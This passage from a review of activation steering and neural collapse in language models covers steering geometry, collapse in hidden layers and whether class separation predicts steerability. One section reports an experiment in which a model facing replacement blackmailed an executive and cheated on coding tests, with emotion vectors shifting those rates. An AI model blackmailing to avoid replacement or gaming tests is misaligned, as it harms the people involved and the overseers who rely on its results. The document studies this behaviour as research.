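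It is unclear how far these findings carry over to behaviours. Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which the answer is a value of the concept, so the order of the values is visible in the output. They note that refusal and sycophancy are untested and that such concepts may combine several shapes. Fitting the curves for letters and ages also required knowing the order of the values beforehand.

### A different cylinder around every input

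Steering could also fail on some inputs but not others even when every concept is a straight direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, so pushing on one concept also pushes on others.

For a given input and target concept, they describe the surroundings of the activation with three parts:

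- The central axis runs from the input's own activation to that of a fluent answer expressing the concept. Moving along it is the ideal way to steer this input.
- The normal plane is at right angles to the axis. One of its two directions is the part of the target concept's direction that does not lie along the axis. The other is the main direction in which the remaining concepts depart from the axis.
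- A sensitive sector is a range of directions within the plane, like a slice of a disc, in which the target concept's contribution outweighs that of all other concepts together.

A steering vector is an average over many examples, so it rarely points exactly along any one input's axis. It has a component along that axis, a component in the normal plane and a remainder that Gao and colleagues expect to matter little. If the component in the plane falls in a sensitive sector, the concept appears at a low steering strength. Another input has a different axis and different sectors, so the same vector's component in the plane can fall outside them and bring in competing concepts instead.

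The sectors are hard to predict because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, if the directions of three concepts lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, their unit vectors add up to zero. Adding one unit of the first concept is then the same movement as removing one unit each of the second and third, so the movement alone does not show which happened. Gao and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that no rule can reliably find the sensitive sector from the axis and the steering vector.

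The theorem is limited because it leaves out the activation from which steering starts. In the theory's idealised space, each point corresponds to one output, so the starting activation and the steering vector together determine the result. A predictor that used the whole activation, or the Jacobian of the later layers at that input, might predict the result even when the axis alone cannot.

To look for the structure proposed in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) trained steering vectors for single inputs at 20 different maximum lengths. Gao took the main direction of these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then measured how well the model produced the target text at many points around the axis. In one example, a user asks for help with a crossword and the target concept is C/C++ syntax. Steering in sensitive directions soon turned the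 answer into an introduction to programming, while in other directions the answer still offered crossword tips. The better and worse directions stayed in roughly the same place as the steering strength increased. This is more informative than the fact that they exist, because almost any smooth function is higher on one side of a disc than on the other.

The larger experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, at two layers each. A judge model, which agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 answers, labelled each output as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. Three tests followed:

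- The researchers gradually shrank the part of each steering vector that was off the input's axis. The concept then appeared later, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. Shrinking this part also shortens the whole vector, which would delay both effects by itself.
- They compared steerability with a formula based on the angle between the steering vector and the axis. The correlation had a single peak as they varied the formula's exponents, as the theory predicts. Since they picked the best exponents at each step, a good fit is weak support.
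- They checked whether inputs with similar axes needed similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The third result is the most relevant to class separation. Separation and the average agreement between examples both describe a whole dataset, and under the cylindrical account such measures can predict average steerability. But the account also predicts that two inputs can respond differently to the same vector even when they are equally far from their class mean and have nearly the same axis. It also explains why agreement might be a better guide than separation, since agreement measures how well the average vector matches the individual axes. Gao and colleagues cite Bas and Novak's null result as evidence against separation as a predictor, but that result concerns only raw distance.

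However, a noisy measurement would also produce a correlation near zero. Under complete collapse, all inputs of a class would share one activation and one axis, so in the last layer they would all respond alike to steering. The cylindrical account therefore depends on variation within the classes, whereas in the days-of-the-week example steering can go wrong without any such variation.

### Direction carries the concept, length affects the text

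Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated these two changes in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews.

They first trained linear probes on three versions of each activation: the full activation, its direction alone (the activation rescaled to length 1), and its length alone. The accuracy of probes using only the direction was within one percentage point of that of probes using the full activation. Probes using only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, sentiment accuracy was 92.5% from the full activation, 92.4% from the direction and 53.4% from the length.

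They then steered each activation until it had a chosen cosine with the steering vector, and changed its length separately. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, measured the damage. The table gives averages over models and datasets:

| Cosine with steering vector | Perplexity relative to no steering, original length | Same, 20% longer | Change in target behaviour, original length | Same, 20% longer |
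|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer almost halved the perplexity and barely changed the behaviour. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length can't represent enough of the rest of the context. Changing the direction had a much larger effect on perplexity than changing the length. At the original length, turning the activation from a cosine of 0.3 to 0.7 raised perplexity about 90-fold and reduced the gain in the target behaviour. Direction therefore represents the concept, and changing it too much causes most of the incoherence.

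An activation can have exactly the intended amount of a concept and still be in the wrong place, because the rest of its direction matters too. When the researchers kept the length and the cosine fixed and rotated the remaining part of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average. It rose more when they rotated towards directions in which real activations vary most.

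This creates a problem for CDNV, which counts variation in length as spread within a class. In Gemma 2 9B, the length of the last prompt token's activation varied by 53% of its average, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. Suppose the activations in each class all pointed in exactly the same direction, but their lengths varied by 53%, and the two class means were 0.3 average lengths apart. CDNV would be about 3, which looks like no collapse, even though a probe could identify the concept perfectly from direction.

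The effect of a fixed steering vector also depends on the length of the activation it is added to. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 1 turns the activation by 45 degrees, but an activation of length 2 turns by only about 27 degrees. Under the angle-norm account, the same vector should therefore have different effects on inputs that express a concept equally clearly, with the largest differences in models such as Gemma. The account also predicts that rescaling all activations to the same length before computing CDNV would make CDNV a better predictor of steerability.

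### Straight steering of 171 emotions

Emotions come in many kinds and degrees, so they can test whether straight steering fails for every concept with a complicated shape. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested this kind of steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and then removed the main directions in which emotionally neutral text varies. Apart from this last step, the emotion vectors are the centred class means of neural collapse.

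The 171 emotion vectors are far from forming a simplex. A simplex would spread their variance equally over 170 dimensions, so any two dimensions would hold 1.2% of it. The two main dimensions of the emotion vectors hold 41%. The first runs from fear to joy and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of intensity. Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, have similar vectors, while joy and sadness point in opposing directions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since word meanings alone might produce the same pattern.

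Straight steering nevertheless had large effects. In one test, the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of unsteered runs. In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and the researchers counted how often it cheated to pass the checks. Steering strength is given as a fraction of the typical length of an activation:

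| Behaviour | Emotion vector | Strength | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0.05 | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 0.05 | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on tests | Desperate | 0.1 | about 5% | about 70% |
| Cheating on tests | Calm | 0.1 | about 65% | about 10% |

The vectors also changed which activities the model said it preferred. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how closely that emotion's activation had tracked the model's preferences beforehand. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In Llama 2's multiple-choice test, sycophancy had hardly responded to its own vector. A behaviour that hardly responds to one vector may therefore respond to another, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct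 comparison.

These results rule out the idea that straight steering works only for concepts with a few clear classes. They are easier to reconcile with a more careful version of the shape view, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. On a circle, for example, moving along the tangent by a tenth of the radius ends only 0.5% of the radius away from the circle. Small pushes affected blackmail and cheating, but nobody has measured how sharply the emotion activations curve, so it is unclear how short those pushes were relative to the radius of the curve.

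It may also matter whether real activations fill the space between the classes. Text can be mildly sad, neutral or mildly happy, so a line from sadness to joy plausibly passes through activations that the model often produces, but no day of the week lies at the centre of the others. A concept that comes in degrees would then not necessarily be safe to steer along a straight line. Age also comes in degrees, but for ages from 10 to 100, straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with more than 0.99 for distances along the fitted curve.

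One emotion vector, "angry", increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate declined. At 0.1, the model was so angry that it exposed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage and so did not count as blackmail. The vector was still pushing the model towards anger, so the reversal is not evidence of a curved representation. It happened because moderate anger led to more blackmail and extreme anger led to less, which no measure of the distance between angry and calm activations would reveal.

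## Whether the hidden layers of language models collapse at all

Neural collapse can explain steering only in layers where collapse occurs. Papyan and colleagues observed it in the last layer before the output, but researchers usually steer in the middle of the network. Even if collapse reaches the hidden layers of ordinary classifiers, it may not occur in language models for concepts they weren't trained to separate.

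### Hidden layers of image classifiers

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer fully connected network and two standard convolutional networks on five image datasets. They then passed the training images through each network and measured three of the four properties of neural collapse at each hidden layer.

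- **Variability collapse:** the variation within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off.
- **Simplex arrangement:** the class means kept moving towards equal, maximal angles through the whole depth of the network. Their lengths became more equal too, but less consistently.
- **Nearest-mean rule:** on handwritten digits and house numbers, choosing the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer already gave the network's final answer for every training image. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, this happened only in the last layers.

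CIFAR100 was also the exception to the first finding, because training did not clearly reduce the variation within its classes. It has by far the most classes of the five datasets, and language models have many more. Parker and colleagues did not test new images, and they left out classifier alignment because they saw no useful meaning for it in a hidden layer.

Their measure of variability collapse was a version of the original one from Papyan and colleagues, which is

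(1/K) · tr(Σ_B⁺ Σ_W)

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, tr adds up the diagonal entries and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse drops every direction in which the class means do not differ. For two classes of equal size, the measure works out to 2/d′², so it depends on the spread along the line between the means and ignores all other spread. The earlier example in 4,096 dimensions, with a CDNV of about 10 and a d′ of 20, would score 0.005 and look almost fully collapsed. The simpler ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which several theorists use, equals four times the CDNV for two classes. Whether a layer counts as collapsed can therefore depend on which of these measures a researcher chooses. What fell early in the image classifiers was the kind of spread that matters most for steering.

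### When collapse in hidden layers is optimal

Theorists study whether hidden layers collapse by working out which arrangement of activations gives the lowest training loss, including a penalty on large weights. That arrangement depends on the architecture.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, extended the unconstrained features model so that several ordinary layers follow an early part of the network that can produce any activations. With at least six classes and four ordinary layers, or ten classes and three, full collapse in every layer does not give the lowest loss. A weight penalty spread over many layers acts roughly like a penalty on the number of dimensions the activations occupy. Collapse in this model puts the class means at right angles, which takes one dimension per class, and an arrangement that uses fewer dimensions has a lower loss.

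Their alternative comes from graph theory. Joining every pair of five points gives ten lines. Each line stands for a class and each point for a dimension. In the hidden layers, a class has equal positive values in the two dimensions at the ends of its line and zero in the others. Ten classes fit into five dimensions instead of ten. Two classes whose lines share a point are 60 degrees apart, and all other pairs are 90 degrees apart, so the angles are no longer equal. The examples of each class still shrink to a single point in the last layer, because this requires no extra dimensions.

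In this model, the optimal solution has tight classes that are not evenly spaced. The result assumes squared-error loss, classes of equal size, a penalty on every weight matrix and no residual connections. Earlier work had shown that full collapse remains optimal when there are only two classes. That two-class result does not cover an ordinary contrast dataset, because the language model did not train on those two classes alone.

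Training also does not always find the best solution. In experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, a strong weight penalty, a high learning rate or a narrow network made the compact arrangement more likely. Networks with the opposite settings often collapsed instead, although a better solution existed.

Transformers have residual connections, which change the result. In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the best solutions approach full collapse in the last layer as the network gets deeper. The distance from collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is now the number of blocks, so a network four times as deep can get about twice as close.

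The proof uses the fact that a residual network can split one large change into many small ones. Suppose the network has to multiply a number by e^a. Each of L layers can multiply it by about 1 + a/L, which takes a weight of a/L per layer. The squared weights add up to

L · (a/L)² = a²/L

which goes to zero as L grows. A very deep network can therefore move its activations almost anywhere at almost no cost, which is what the unconstrained features model assumes.

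The theorem needs several conditions:

- Training finds the best possible solution.
- The classes are equally large.
- The same input always has the same label.
- In transformers with the usual two linear layers in each feed-forward part, the weight penalty outside the last layer shrinks as the network gets deeper.

The result extends to any fixed number of layers at the end of the network, but not to the middle layers where researchers usually steer.

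Deeper networks collapsed more in experiments with up to 34 blocks. Some of these experiments used small transformers to classify film reviews, so collapse is not limited to images. But pretraining on text violates the third condition, because the same context can have many continuations, and Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse in that case.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, do describe the middle layers, but only for networks without nonlinearities. They measure variability collapse by tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) and find that each layer multiplies it by the same factor, approximately 1 − r/N, where N is the width of the network. Over L layers the ratio falls to about

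e^(−rL/N)

of its value at the input. The rate r depends on the data and the architecture. In wide networks, depth and width affect the total only through L/N, so a network that is twice as deep and twice as wide compresses its classes by the same total amount.

The law requires data so symmetrical that exchanging two examples of one class, or two whole classes, leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. Under this assumption the class means form a simplex from the start, so the law can describe only variability collapse. Linear networks that the researchers trained on sampled data followed the law after a slower start in the first layers. In the nonlinear classifiers of Parker and colleagues, however, most of the compression came early.

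### Tokens as classes

A language model's training task is to choose the next token, so the natural first test treats tokens as classes. Wu and Papyan ran the first large test of this kind. They list four conditions under which collapse normally appears, and next-token prediction breaks all of them:

- **Few classes:** a simplex needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. Their vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, while the activations of their widest models had 1,024 entries.
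- **Balanced classes:** some tokens are far more common than others. The average token had about 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- **Unambiguous labels:** more than half of the training texts began with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of these continued with a comma.
- **Training past zero error:** language models usually see their training data only a few times and never stop making errors on it.

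The researchers trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had 1 to 12 layers and were trained for 1 to 10 passes through the data. The researchers measured the last layer before the unembedding. As the models grew and trained for longer, the variation within token classes fell, and the token with the nearest class mean more often matched the model's prediction. The class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, although their similarities varied more from pair to pair. The exception was the average alignment between class means and output weights, which did not clearly increase with scale.

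The fall in variation is partly uncertain because Wu and Papyan divided CDNV by the squared distance between the class means a second time, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. If all activations double in length, ordinary CDNV stays the same, but this modified version falls to a quarter. The class means in these models did grow longer with width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may come from longer activations and not from tighter classes.

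The collapse measures also correlated with how well a model predicted new text. Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Among these copies, variability collapse accounted for 19% of the variance in validation loss, classifier alignment for 32% and agreement with the nearest-mean rule for 49%. Alignment was therefore related to validation loss among models of equal size, even though it did not grow with scale.

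Wu and Papyan left the hidden layers to future work. They mention an earlier finding that the variation within a word's representations, relative to the variation between words, increases with depth. The opposite happens in image classifiers, but the earlier study did not subtract the overall mean first, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Too many classes for a simplex

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) describes what replaces the simplex when there are too many classes for it, specifically between d + 2 and 2d classes in d dimensions. The result assumes unconstrained features of fixed length and a limiting form of the training loss that depends only on the worst-classified example. Under these assumptions, an arrangement is optimal exactly when all class vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. Each activation still equals the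 output weights of its class, so classifier alignment holds.

The smallest example is four classes in two dimensions, where the optimal arrangement is a square. In the earlier calculation, steering between neighbouring corners of a square also changed the scores of the other two classes. Perfect training would not remove these side effects, although they looked like a consequence of imperfect collapse.

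Side effects can also depend on which two classes the steering moves between. Six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in planes at right angles. Steering between two corners of one triangle leaves the scores of the other four classes unchanged. Steering from one triangle to the other raises the scores of the two remaining classes in the source triangle and lowers those of the other two in the target triangle.

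Real vocabularies are far too large for this result, which allows at most two classes per dimension. Even the widest models that Wu and Papyan trained had more than 28 tokens per dimension, so some token vectors must be less than 90 degrees apart. As the number of classes grows without limit, the best arrangement approaches an even spread over the sphere, which is the tendency Wu and Papyan observed.

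### Meaning before collapse

Collapse around tokens would not necessarily make activations cluster by concept. Long contexts are nearly always unique, so the training data usually contains only one next token for each. Collapse theory predicts that, with enough training on such data, activations will depend only on that token. If two contexts about red objects had different next tokens, their activations would then be no more alike than those of any other two contexts with different next tokens.

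*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with small transformers and artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input contains a shade of colour, a variety of shape and an identification number. The correct output is a single token for the combination of colour and shape, so "dark red" and "small circle" give "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight output tokens. The training loss treats these as unrelated labels, so it never directly rewards the model for representing red circles and red squares alike.

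After about 30 passes through the 800 examples, the models' last-layer activations were more similar when two inputs shared a colour or a shape. In some models, the similarities almost perfectly matched the number of shared attributes. After 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened greatly, and the activations were much closer to a simplex, in which all eight labels are equally far apart. Both the early structure and the later shift towards a simplex were stronger in larger models, so the early structure was not a result of too little space.

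Two more realistic languages produced a similar sequence. In the one with nested grammar, some grouping by meaning was still visible at the end, especially in the narrowest models.

Earlier researchers attributed such groupings to next tokens shared by different contexts. Here the groupings appeared even though contexts with different labels shared no next tokens. They also appeared while training was still incomplete, and real language models rarely see a text thousands of times. The structure that makes concepts steerable may therefore exist because language models stop well short of collapse. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same sequence occurs when a model sees only new text. They found that semantic structure can remain visible in early and middle layers, while structure based on the output token is strongest near the output.

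### Collapsed tokens and scattered concepts

Perfect collapse around tokens can even leave a concept badly scattered. Suppose the eight labels of the colour-and-shape language form an exact simplex with class means of length 1. Now treat "red" and "blue" as two classes of four labels each. The squared distance between the two colour means is 4/7, and the variance within each colour is 6/7. This gives

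CDNV = (6/7 + 6/7) / (2 · 4/7) = 1.5

although every label has shrunk to a single point. With K labels split into two halves, the value is (K − 2)/4, so it rises with the number of labels. It is also the same for any split into halves, including one with no meaning at all. Meanwhile d′ is infinite, because all red labels have the same position along the line between the colour means. The original measure of Papyan and colleagues would therefore report complete collapse for colour, while CDNV would report none.

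Honesty, like colour here, is not one of the model's output labels, so whether its classes are tight has to be tested separately from whether tokens collapse.

### How concept separation changes with depth

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured the separation of seven concepts in every layer of 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each one, Henry used 250 contrasting pairs of texts and recorded the activation at the last token. The separation measure is

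S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(V₊ + V₋))

where V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the two classes. Squaring it shows that CDNV = 1/S².

In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, credibility was the best separated of the seven concepts, reaching an S of 1.17 at layer 45. Its CDNV was therefore about 0.73, well above the zero of full collapse, and the other six concepts had higher CDNVs throughout. Newer models may separate concepts better, but the most steerable behaviours in Llama 2 also seem far from collapse, judging by Braun's angles between individual differences and the steering vector.

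Separation also doesn't increase steadily with depth. In GPT-2 XL, negation was best separated at layer 13, four other concepts between layers 21 and 24, and causation at layer 25. Many concepts had more than one peak. In Pythia 1.4B, temporal order had one at layer 4 and a stronger one at layer 12. When a concept had two peaks, the directions between its class means usually differed considerably between the peaks, with average cosines from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, so the later peak was not simply a tighter version of the earlier one.

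The number of peaks depends on the threshold for counting them. Henry counts a peak if it rises above its surroundings by at least 0.5% of the highest separation, which gives an average of 2.2 peaks per concept and model. In GPT-2 XL, this threshold gives ten peaks across the seven concepts, but a threshold of 10% gives only seven.

Separation tends to decline in the last layers. For a larger set of 17 concepts in 28 models, Henry reports an average decay ratio of 0.848 between the last peak and the final layer. If this ratio is the final separation divided by the peak separation, CDNV rises by about 39% over those layers.

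The study's second version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims of the first, including that concepts form in a consistent order across models. The median rank correlation behind that claim fell from 0.47 to 0.05 when Henry recalculated it, and the data confirmed none of the seven predictions Henry had made beforehand. A single language model generated all the texts, so the measurements partly reflect how that model portrays each concept.

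Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied the time horizon of a plan or event, a concept that comes in degrees. They gave seven models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters sentences that differed only in a phrase such as "tomorrow", covering ten horizons from one day to five hundred years. In each layer, they trained a probe to separate short from long horizons and projected the average activation for each horizon onto the probe's direction. The position along that direction rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time. The fit was good at every depth, with an average R² above 0.9 in all seven models, and in most it was even better in late layers.

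The size of the effect, however, measured as the slope of the line relative to the scale of each layer, peaked in the early to middle layers and then declined towards the output. The models therefore kept the horizons in order through the last layer, but the differences between them became relatively smaller. A probe's accuracy can stay high even as these differences shrink.

Gupta and Shenk also compared the shapes of the activation clouds for the shortest and longest horizons, using a method that detects clusters and loops. When the prompts stated the horizon, the difference in loops peaked 20% to 32% of the way through all seven models and then fell by 37% to 79%. This measure is only loosely related to class separation, because it depends on the clouds' shapes and would not change if the clouds moved further apart.

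Gupta and Shenk found little benefit in steering along a curve. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the straight and curved paths gave practically equally natural outputs at every depth. The clearest exception was Gemma 2 2B with prompts that only implied the time horizon. Straight steering therefore seems adequate for time horizon, a diffuse concept, although Gupta and Shenk measured output probabilities and not the plans that the models would write.

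These profiles differ from those of image classifiers, where later layers keep the classes tight and continue to spread them apart. Every layer of an image classifier can help separate the classes because the model is trained to output their labels. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so a concept such as credibility matters only insofar as it affects that token. The last layers can therefore lose some of the concept's separation while aligning representations more closely with the unembedding.

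The evidence so far does not support a strong form of the separation view, that steering works because the concept's classes have nearly collapsed. A weaker form could still be true, because the correlation that Bhattarai and Alhanai found depends only on relative differences in separation.

### What complete collapse would cost

Collapse around a concept would give every honest answer the same activation. The colour-and-shape language shows that collapse around tokens could also make steering worse. Suppose a researcher tries to turn a blue circle into a red circle, using the average red activation minus the average blue activation as the steering vector.

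In the early phase of training, each activation is approximately the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Adding the vector replaces blue with red and leaves the circle alone. After collapse, the activations form a simplex and no longer have separate parts. The vector now raises the scores of all four red labels equally and lowers those of all four blue labels equally. If the output weights equal the class means in both cases, with colour and shape parts of length 1 before collapse and class means of length 1 after it, the scores for a steered blue circle are:

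| Label | Before collapse, α = 1 | After collapse, α = 1 | After collapse, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Each other red shape | 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Each other blue shape | 0 | −0.43 | −1 |

An ordinary steering strength changes the answer from "blue circle" to "red circle" before collapse, but leaves it unchanged after collapse. Red shapes then score highest only above α = 2, and all four have the same score, so steering gives the right colour but loses the shape.

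A vector from blue circle to red circle would still work perfectly in the collapsed layer. But the researcher would need a separate vector for every answer, which defeats the purpose of steering a general concept. A transformer might recover some of the lost content from other tokens through attention, so the damage in a real model could be smaller than in this example.

Image classifiers offer some evidence that the last layer loses useful information. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, took trained networks, left them unchanged and trained a new linear classifier on the activations of each layer. They then tested these classifiers on images from a different distribution, such as one in which rare combinations of attributes are more common. The classifiers in this comparison learned only from the original distribution:

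| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The percentages are accuracies for the group of images on which each classifier did worst. For rare groups, new images were also further from the training images in the last layer than in earlier ones. The advantage of earlier layers was much smaller for other kinds of change, averaging at most about two percentage points on four variants of ImageNet with unusual styles or difficult images.

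Steering often involves a similar change of distribution, for example when a researcher computes a vector from multiple-choice questions and applies it to free text. A less collapsed layer might then give a vector that transfers better. However, Uselis and Oh did not measure neural collapse and mention it only as a possible reason for the last layer's poor results. They also suggest that the last layer may memorise rare training examples. Their results show that earlier layers keep more information that a linear classifier can use on unfamiliar inputs. They did not test whether adding a vector at those layers would change the output as intended.

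## Whether separation causes steerability or only accompanies it

Language models don't show neural collapse around concepts, but behaviours with better-separated classes still tend to steer better. If separation causes steerability, training a model to hold two classes further apart should make a behaviour easier to steer, but if something else produces both, such training may not help. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their correlations cannot establish whether separation is the cause and that an unknown third variable may explain them.

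At least four explanations fit the correlation:

- **Direct cause:** tight, distant classes make steering work, because one shift then suits nearly every example.
- **A well-estimated vector:** when the examples scatter less, the difference of means comes closer to the direction that the model uses. Separation then helps only by giving a better vector.
- **A clean contrast dataset:** if the positive and negative examples differ clearly in the behaviour and in little else, the classes separate well and the vector also steers well.
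- **A shared trend:** separation and steerability both rise with depth or with training, for unrelated reasons.

Depth alone does not explain the correlation, which hardly fell when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for layer. Differences between datasets are harder to rule out. Braun found that the same behaviours steered well under all seven kinds of prompt tested, which is evidence against the prompts' wording as the explanation, but the questions themselves could still be responsible. Braun also found that d′ and the agreement between individual differences rise and fall together across the 36 datasets, so those data cannot show which of the two matters.

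### Whether steering needs a precise direction

The second explanation assumes that each behaviour has one true direction and that a vector works to the extent that it matches that direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* disputes this by proving that many different vectors added at one layer can produce indistinguishable behaviour, so no one can infer a unique direction from the behaviour. In experiments on several models and traits, adding a perpendicular component to a vector preserved 95% to 100% of the vector's effect.

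In their artificial data, Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the quality of a vector by π, its cosine with the true direction. Adding an error perpendicular to the true direction and equal to it in length would lower π from 1 to 0.71. If steering still works with errors of that size, π is a poor guide to how well a vector works.

Some errors do matter, however. Azizi and colleagues measured how sharply the model's loss on the target behaviour curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. Removing the component along the sharpest directions barely changed the vector, whose cosine with the original stayed above 0.974 and whose length typically fell by less than 3%. Yet the curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions, and by up to a factor of 12. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way.

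The two results are compatible if sharp directions are rare. Suppose 10 of 4,096 dimensions are sharp. A random error has about 5% of its length in those 10 dimensions, so it is usually harmless, but an error that lies along them could reverse the behaviour. The effect of an error would then depend on whether the later layers respond to it, which neither π nor CDNV measures. This explanation fits the output view better than the idea of a single true direction.

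### How steerability appears during training

Comparing behaviours with each other mixes up separation with everything else that distinguishes them. One can instead follow a single behaviour through training, as She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, did. They used Crystal and Amber, two models with about 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from the whole of pretraining. Most of the steering results come from Crystal:

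1. The researchers took a checkpoint every 15,000 training steps and briefly fine-tuned it on dialogue, because raw checkpoints answered prompts with unrelated text.
2. They gave it pairs of short scenarios, such as one that would cause anger and one that would cause sadness, and recorded the activation at the last token.
3. As the steering vector, they took the main direction of variation among the differences between paired activations.
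4. They added this vector to the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the answers. A steered answer from the finished chat model defined a score of 10.

They used this rating to measure linear steerability for emotions. To track the representation itself, they computed the dot product of the vector with the activations of new scenarios and called it the ID score. They interpret a rising score as growing linear separability. But the score does not compare the distance between classes with the spread within them, so it is neither CDNV nor d′.

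Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and steering towards them was still unreliable at the end of pretraining. The ID scores for anger looked like noise until 48% of training, and after 68% they exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before the steering vector could induce it, so having the concept was not enough for steering to work.

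She and colleagues also steered towards correct answers on four multiple-choice datasets covering science questions and reading comprehension. Here steerability meant that the vector raised accuracy. They compared the checkpoint where this began with the one where the ID score jumped most from one layer to the next:

| Dataset | Largest jump in ID score | Steering begins to raise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
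| OBQA | 63% of training | 65% |
| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC Easy | 100% | 98% |

Comparing checkpoints from one training run gives stronger evidence than comparing behaviours at a single checkpoint, because the concept, the example texts and the architecture stay the same. A difference in dataset quality therefore cannot explain why steering fails at one checkpoint and works at a later one. Different emotions also become steerable at different points in training, which counts against a single trend that makes everything steerable at once.

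The timing is still not evidence that separation causes steerability. A cause has to come before its effect, but on RACE and ARC Easy steering worked slightly before the largest jump, though the gaps are probably too small to establish any order. Unsteered accuracy on ARC Challenge also rose during training, from 40.5% to 49.4% across the fine-tuned checkpoints. The largest single rise, from 43.9% to 46.8%, came between 70% and 78% of training, just after anger became steerable. A generally better model might both separate the scenarios more clearly and respond better to steering. Its output alignment may also have improved, but She and colleagues did not measure that.

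The method raises two further doubts. Because the finished model's answer defined the top of the rating scale, later checkpoints could score higher just by writing more like the finished model. The researchers also recomputed the vector at every checkpoint. Early in training, its direction accounted for about as much variation as the next few directions, so the vector may have been mostly noise. Early steering could then have failed even if the model would have responded to a better vector.

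### Failures that come from the method

A behaviour that looks unsteerable in a finished model may also just need a better vector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. For each concept, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to comment on 400 general statements. Half of the prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They then looked for a vector that distinguishes the two halves.

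They first changed only the token from which they took the activations. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which tell the model that its turn begins. These are the shares of concepts that they steered successfully:

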